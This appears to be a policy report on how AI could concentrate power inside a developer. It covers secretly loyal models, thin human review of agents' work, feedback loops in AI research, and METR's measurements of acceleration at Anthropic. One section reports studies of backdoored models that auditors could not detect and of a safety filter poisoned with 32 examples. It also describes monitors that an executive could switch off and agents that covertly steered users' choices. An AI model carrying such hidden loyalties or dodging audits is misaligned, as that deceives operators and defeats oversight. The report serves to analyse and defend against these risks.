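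The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and it describes the systems of April 2025 as far short of that. AI has since outperformed experts in parts of mathematics, but this is weak evidence about its skill at political strategy or persuasion. The two kinds of loyalty become dangerous in the way the paper describes only once governments or armies depend on the systems. Exclusive access can be dangerous without that dependence, so it is the closest of the three to private use by a developer.

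The release gap makes the other dangers worse. An executive with a much better model than anyone else could use it to design loyalties that outside auditors, working with weaker tools, could not detect. Forethought thinks the risk would be considerably higher if one AI project were far ahead of the others, but still serious if several companies were about equally capable.

### Fewer people who can refuse or report

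Training and releasing a frontier model currently takes many people, any of whom can object, resign or call a journalist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement about pacing AI development. The public knows about the fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic largely because more than two dozen people were willing to talk about them. If AI systems did most of the work, these companies would have fewer employees who could object or speak out.

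A company could end up in this position without meaning to, because AI is cheaper than researchers and people slow the work down once everything around them is automated. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research from people to agents "Handoff". They divide it into the transfer of the work, the review of that work, and the decisions about what to do next.

Human safety reviewers already see almost none of the work that AI agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of agents' activity, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. Reviewers therefore see between one in a million and one in two million records. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions were escalated for review. These figures don't count engineers who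 check an agent's work as part of their own, and the Anthropic estimate covers only its most-used internal platform.

People still make the large decisions, such as setting research direction and approving releases. Pistillo and colleagues see early signs that companies are starting to hand these decisions to AI as well, and warn that misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) could then steer the research. Keeping the decisions in human hands would reduce that danger but would do less to prevent concentrated power, because the people who make them are chief executives, chief scientists, senior safety officers and committees. If AI can replace everyone below them, the company can lose most of the people who could stop them, even though humans still make the decisions.

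A formal right to approve decisions may also give little real control. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned participants' AI agents an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Someone who controlled the agents' instructions could perhaps steer colleagues who thought they were deciding for themselves.

Automation could also add scrutiny. AI monitors can read far more than a human team, and a company could instruct them to report wrongdoing to its board or to a regulator. Whether this would restrain the company's leaders depends on who can change those instructions. An executive with the right permissions could switch a monitor off, whereas leaders would have to persuade or replace an engineer who refused an order, and the engineer might tell someone.

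### How serious and how treatable secret loyalties are

Declared loyalties are easier to deal with than secret ones, because customers, regulators and the press can object to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor.

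*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, distinguishes such loyalties by when they take effect and what the model then does. A loyalty could take effect only after a particular password, or in any conversation that offers an opportunity. The model's actions could range from planting a specific flaw in software to working out for itself how best to help its principal.

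Lamerton and Roger have already produced the narrow kind of loyalty in experiments, by training versions of Qwen-2.5, a set of openly available models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. In realistic tests, auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

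Nobody knows whether current methods could produce the broader kind of secret loyalty, in which a model uses its own judgement about when and how to help. *AI Integrity* (2026) places sophisticated secret loyalties towards the difficult end of a scale of attacks, among those that require internal access. This requirement makes them hard for most criminals, but company executives have that access or can order someone to give it to them.

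One suggestive but inconclusive case comes from July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Outsiders could notice the behavior because Grok 4 was publicly available. If only a few executives used a model, far fewer people could notice anything odd.

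Kwon and colleagues call the threat addressable mainly because a secret loyalty has to benefit someone in particular. This gives testers a more definite target than they have when looking for unintended goals in general. They can list likely principals, put the model in situations where one of them stands to gain, and compare its behaviour in similar situations involving someone else. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it treats a certain person as special, though it may be hard to distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a famous person.

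These tests can fail if the person who installed the loyalty also controls the testing. In one experiment the summary cites, 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. The summary therefore advises developers not to trust anyone, including executives, with access to the training process by default, and advises governments to get their testing tools from independent sources. So the threat looks addressable where a company's leaders let others check them, or where someone can make them do so.

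### Why separation leaves the chain of command alone

All of these dangers come from a company's authority over its own staff and systems. Marlow's chief executive can decide which teams may use an unreleased model, appoint the people who control its training and replace engineers with agents. Supplying Marlow with cloud computing or chips gives a company no say in these decisions, so giving the suppliers different owners would not reduce the chief executive's authority.

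Investors sometimes have a say, but separation would not necessarily improve matters. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the same trust would still choose a majority of the board if they had to sell. Separation would change more at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's executives would no longer oversee it if the models became a separate company. Whoever ran that company would have the same power to restrict access and no parent company to answer to.

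Separation might keep more developers in business, which would help if the greatest danger is a single company far ahead of the rest. But each would still have its own chief executive, its own internal models, and fewer and fewer people able to object. To change the chain of command, a law would have to set rules on who inside the company may use an unreleased model and who else has to agree.

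## How research automation can widen a developer's lead

AI research is an obvious use for a chief executive who controls an unreleased model, because the company already does that work and knows how to check it. Unlike the model's other uses, this one also makes the model better, so Marlow may widen its lead over rivals that were only slightly behind when it started.

### The software feedback loop

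In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then does the next round of improvement faster on the same chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including a model's architecture, its training algorithm and data, and the tools that let it act as an agent.

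Marlow's model would first try each change to the training method on a smaller model. If the changed method worked better than the old one, Marlow would use it in the next full training run, and the resulting model would take over the research.

Some changes make a model more capable, and others get the same performance from less compute. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that by 2017 the best image recognition systems needed one eighteenth as much compute to run as 2012 systems with the same performance. The requirement had halved about every 15 months. Efficiency gains also let Marlow do more research. Halving the compute needed to run a model lets Marlow run twice as many copies, and halving the compute needed to train one lets it train a larger and usually more capable model for the same money.

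The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

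The loop has a delay because training a new frontier model takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model is much faster, so a company in a hurry would probably do a lot of it between full training runs.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Research usually gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy improvements first. For automated research to accelerate progress, it has to add research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers measure this balance with a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input. If doubling the research input doubles software quality, r is 1.

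Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good gives Marlow, in effect, twice as many researchers. If r is above 1, this more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the company has automated all its research.

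Chan and colleagues derive this condition from an equation that economists use for innovation. Let *A* be the quality of the software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Then:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help (it is lower if they duplicate each other's work) and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, only if r (which equals λ/β) is greater than 1.

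Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and concluded that r is probably above 1. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI ranging from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also cites Davidson and Houlden, who adjust for kinds of progress other than efficiency and arrive at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it about 50% likely that the software loop alone would accelerate, if regulation and conflict don't get in the way.

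Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are also highly uncertain, since only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1 and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

These numbers might be too high for a company whose supply of chips is fixed. They come from years when researchers' compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may have needed more chips. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs and much less in small ones. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the answer in either direction. The numbers might also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat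 better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher could.

If r stayed at the central estimates, progress would accelerate quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times faster, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what used to take a year would take about five weeks.

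This calculation leaves out delays that could matter. By the third doubling, it has software quality doubling in under three months, less time than a full training run now takes. It therefore works only if training gets quicker or companies find most of their gains by improving existing models. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, which is plausible, but nobody knows by how much. The equation also stops making sense if extended far enough. With the same numbers, every doubling after the ninth, however many there are, happens within the next two months.

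Real progress would eventually hit a limit. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts that limit about 13 orders of magnitude away in effective compute, which is the amount of compute that would give the same result with the old software. Recent generations of GPT models have each taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so software alone may allow about four more jumps of that size. Nine doublings would be a little less than one jump.

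If the software loop slows down early, AI could still speed up its own progress by designing better chips and eventually building them. Davidson and colleagues think the combination of better software and better chip designs has about a 75% chance of accelerating, and that adding automated chip production raises the chance to about 90%. But new designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and new factories take years to build. Marlow would also need companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to cooperate, so they would share in any resulting power. The software loop matters most for a separated industry because Marlow can run it alone on rented machines.

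### The slowest step

The analysis of r assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a process has less and less effect as the remaining parts take up more of the time. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. When AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole is only about nine times as fast, and it can't become more than ten times as fast however much the AI speeds up.

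The last few human tasks therefore matter a great deal. If Marlow automates another 5% of the work, so that people do 5% instead of 10%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. At that rate, an infinitely fast Claude would finish a session only 1.25 times as quickly, while removing the waits would let it finish five times as quickly. The waiting may slow work less than this suggests, since an engineer can run several sessions at once and leave some idle.

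Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that human bottlenecks do not prevent runaway growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model covers a whole economy, in which higher output pays for more research, so one company with a fixed number of chips would find such growth harder to achieve.

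### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree on whether the loop will accelerate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people at some important things.

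Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation might go. In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the research, and a 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold. In a fizzle, automation also spreads, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, which roughly corresponds to r below 1. In the Amdahl's law scenario, some tasks remain hard to automate, which keeps overall progress at a manageable pace. In an "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of contribution that only people can make. Progress could then be very fast, with people still at the centre of it. In these last two cases AI never takes over all the research, so a high estimate of r would not be very informative.

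New evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can interpret the same result to fit its own view. In 2025 AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign that they lacked general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. When AI automates more research tasks, one side sees the feedback loop strengthening and the other sees AI finishing the tasks that were easiest to specify and check. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

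Chan and colleagues go somewhat further. They argue that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They also admit that the evidence on compute is mixed, that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. The paper's 22 authors include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic and prominent academics. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper should not count as fully independent support for their earlier analysis.

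Anthropic's Jack Clark personally estimates at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, describing this kind of self-improvement as not yet here and not inevitable. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, has called the talk of self-improvement a "hype train", according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that progress might or might not speed up, and that he saw no cause for concern.

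The software loop seems about as likely as not to accelerate after full automation, since the plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1. But a developer's lead can widen even without acceleration. Replacing people with AI could make research several times faster and leave it at that speed, and even a one-off increase would make a head start more valuable.

### Why a fixed head start can become a larger lead

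A developer's time lead is the number of months it is ahead of a rival, and its capability lead is how much more capable its models are at a given moment. Faster research can increase the capability lead while the time lead stays the same.

Suppose Marlow has a rival, Calder, that follows exactly the same path three months later. Marlow's capability lead is then the progress it has made in the last three months, which is roughly the time lead multiplied by its current speed. The table measures this lead in years of progress at the old pace.

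| Speed of research | Capability lead from a one-month time lead | Capability lead from a three-month time lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.08 years | 0.25 years |
| Double | 0.17 years | 0.5 years |
| Ten times | 0.83 years | 2.5 years |

If AI progress runs at ten times its normal speed, a company one month behind trails by ten months of normal progress, which is a larger gap in capability than being nine months behind at normal speed. A doubling of speed may already be realistic, since METR, which evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

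Multiplying the three-month lead by Marlow's current speed overstates the capability lead while research is still accelerating, because Marlow was slower three months ago. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, Marlow would complete its ninth doubling after about 17 months. Calder, three months behind, would have completed about five. The capability lead would have grown from two thirds of a doubling to nearly four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Multiplying three months by Marlow's speed at that point would give nearly three years.

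The time lead grows only if Marlow gets through a stage faster than Calder later does. Marlow might have more compute at that stage, better researchers or fewer human checks. Or something might hold Calder back, such as a regulator, a shortage of chips or its own caution. If each of Calder's doublings took 25% longer than Marlow's, Calder would finish the ninth more than seven months after Marlow, compared with an original time lead of three months.

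Marlow's better model gives it more research labour than Calder has today, but Calder will have the same amount when it reaches the same stage. The feedback loop therefore does not create a lasting difference in inputs by itself. Marlow would have to use its temporary lead to create one, perhaps by raising money for more compute.

A cautious delay also gives up more progress as research speeds up. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next training run, would use up half of a three-month lead at any speed. If research ran ten times faster than normal, the delay would also mean losing more than a year of progress at the normal pace. Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Limiting every developer to twice the normal speed would also keep a three-month lead from amounting to more than six months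 of progress at the normal pace.

### How leads leak away

Rivals rarely have to rediscover everything. They can read published research, hire a competitor's staff, steal its secrets or train their models on its models' answers. Even knowing that something is possible can spare a rival several failed approaches. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the rest of the field, and says Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

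Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. That comparison gives little information about unreleased models. If leading developers use their best models only internally for two to six months before releasing them, open models could be six to ten months behind the models those companies are using.

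Leaks can limit a time lead even when the feedback loop is strong. Suppose everything Marlow learns reaches Calder within six months, and Calder has the compute to use it. Calder should then never be much more than six months behind. But if research moves at ten times its normal speed, six months brings as much progress as five years did before, so Marlow could still have a very large capability lead.

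Internal deployment and automation would also close some of these leaks. Outsiders could not collect answers from a model used only inside the company. A company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who can take ideas to a competitor, and one that depends on its research lead has less reason to publish. Theft would still be possible, and it could do the leader more damage. A thief who copied the weights of Marlow's latest model would get the results of all the research that went into it, and if Calder could run the model, Marlow might immediately lose most of its time lead.

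Slowing returns would shrink the capability lead too. As software approaches its limits, r must eventually fall below 1. If research then slowed from ten times the normal speed back to normal, a three-month time lead would again equal 0.25 years of normal progress once Calder had also finished the fast period. Marlow would have a large advantage only temporarily, but what it did during that time might matter more than the size of its lead afterwards.

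Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, describes how an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest capability leads into decisive ones. The warning about decisive leads is easier to support, because even a temporary lead could be decisive if its holder used it quickly enough. For the lead to be durable, the leader would also need to keep an advantage in compute or other inputs, or stop rivals from learning what it knows.

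## What has been measured inside the developers

AI agents already do much of the research work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to establish how much this speeds up research, because most published figures measure activity, such as the hours agents run or the lines of code they write. The fullest outside assessment of how much faster a developer's models are improving covers only Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

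### Agents at work in OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), until June its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November.

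By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, adding together all the agents that run in parallel and any further agents they launch. One agent left running day and night contributes three workdays. The August figure is therefore what OpenAI would get if each person at work kept a single agent running around the clock.

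Agents' total running time is a poor measure of the research they do. Six hours spent on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as six hours spent fixing a serious bug, and a better model that fixed the bug in three hours would lower the total. Running time can also understate what agents do, since some finish in an hour what would take a person a day.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks with a clear outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate the success rates if agents do worse on work that is hard to judge.

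Agents' work at OpenAI has also become more varied. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and by August they did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell. High-level planning remained a very small part of agents' work. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more compute. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures have risen, in line with Amdahl's law.

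Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and more than 90% by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August.

Anthropic also rates its research work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", meaning it does large pieces under close direction while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. The share of work that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is probably the most telling usage figure, because it reflects who directs the work as well as who does it. The ratings still depend heavily on judgement, since there is no sharp line between collaborating on a project and leading it.

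The models have become better at the relevant tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

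### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the real gain.

Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Suppose AI helps only with the code. Let *M* be how many times more code the researcher produces, and β the share of working time that used to go on coding. In the simplest version of the model, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of

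*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

With eight times the code and half the time spent coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This version assumes that code can partly, but only partly, stand in for other kinds of work. Kwa then varies that assumption, using a number σ that is higher when the two are easier to substitute:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total gain (*U*) |
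|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The total gain hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If extra code is of little use without other work to match it, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously faster to yield eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

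The answer is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked, but is substantially uncertain about it. The same formula gives a gain of 2 if the share was a third, and about 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa also considers that AI may help less with high-stakes code than with routine scripts. This lowers the range to 2.33 to 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. If AI also helped with the other half of the job, the gain would be higher. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

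AI may write longer code than people do, which would inflate these figures. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4, and Kwa's estimate to around 2. Kwa replies that most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Longer code could explain that rise only if newer models were far wordier than their predecessors, and Kwa has not noticed that they are.

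Researchers may also write code that is barely worth having, because writing it now takes them almost no effort. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's dependencies and a whole statistical analysis redone for one sanity check. For this reason, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of AI use. Someone who uses AI to finish a minor task twenty times faster has gained little if the task was not worth doing before. Some people may also write more code because they now enjoy it more, whether or not the research needs it.

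METR has struggled to run a controlled trial, which would be the obvious way to settle this. In its early 2025 trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a second trial, begun in August 2025, no longer gave a reliable answer. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. They probably gain the most from it, so the trial would understate the speed-up. METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

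### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer's researchers could write far more code without its models improving any faster, so it helps to look at the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

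METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

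The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

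The acceleration is hard to see from Anthropic's public releases alone. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by dating them from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress had otherwise not changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

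METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, then on a simple reading AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

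METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

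Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. METR's conclusions still deserve more trust than a company's own, but for the 80% figure in particular, the public has to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement.

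### Twice the progress and ten times the labour

In October, Anthropic employees voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12-fold, though METR gave the polls little weight. In the spring, Anthropic employees' median estimate had been fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called that estimate very unlikely to be right if it meant that all their work, including meetings, went four times as fast.

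But the 12-fold figure might not be absurd. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than model progress has. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.) Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up. For overall progress to double, software progress would have to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. Cotra adjusts this upward because researchers have already used up the easy ideas, and arrives at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

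This is much higher than Kwa's 2.5. Part of the difference may be real, since Kwa's figure covers only help with coding in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers all help in the autumn. But under Cotra's assumptions, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would speed up software by about 1.6 times and overall progress by only 1.3 to 1.4 times. That would still fit METR's wider range. So either researchers' productivity rose very steeply over the summer, or one of the estimates is far off. A 1.9-fold acceleration caused mostly by AI would require a labour gain closer to Cotra's figure than to Kwa's.

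The difference matters for Anthropic's own rules because, as Cotra explains, its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In April Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

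METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

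By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for a doubling. Cotra thinks it already has, but that isn't certain even if METR's figure of 1.9 is exactly right. METR compared the past year with an average over the preceding 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate.

### Are rivals accelerating equally?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI in research far more than they did at the start of the year, and Anthropic's models are improving faster. None of these figures measures concentration, because Anthropic could speed up without gaining on its rivals if they sped up just as much.

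The best measure would compare the developers' internal models directly. An evaluator would give the same tests to each company's best model, record when its staff could first use it, and count the months until a rival's internal model reached the same score. That count would be the time lead, and repeating the tests every few months would show whether it was growing. The difference between the scores on a given day would be the capability lead.

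Suppose Marlow and Calder start at the same level, then Marlow's progress becomes twice as fast and Calder's 1.5 times as fast. After a year, Marlow is ahead by what would have been six months of progress at the old pace, and Calder needs another four months to reach the point Marlow had reached. If both had doubled their pace, neither would be ahead.

No public study seems to have made this comparison. The closest evidence is METR's alternative estimate, which fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The others may be accelerating less than Anthropic, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If so, some of the acceleration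 could be Anthropic catching up, which would make the industry less concentrated.

Other comparisons have worse problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Internal models could rank quite differently from public ones, especially if one company holds its models back longer than another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) compares revenue, which had been growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic. Revenue is better evidence about customers than about research, and a developer that kept its best model for itself would look weaker than it was.

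The usage figures suggest that Anthropic is not alone. OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work rose by more than 80% between mid-August and November. But nobody can convert Anthropic's 30,000 agents into the workdays OpenAI reports without knowing how long the agents run and how many people each company counts as researchers. Pistillo and colleagues complain that developers disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own metrics.

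Even an assessment like METR's at every developer might not show whose pace had risen most. If OpenAI's pace had risen 1.5 times and Anthropic's 1.9 times, a difference large enough to matter within a year or two, intervals as wide as METR's would still mostly overlap. Comparing the internal models' scores directly would avoid much of this problem, because it doesn't require estimating how fast either company was improving in 2024.

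## What separation changes indirectly: compute, money and visibility

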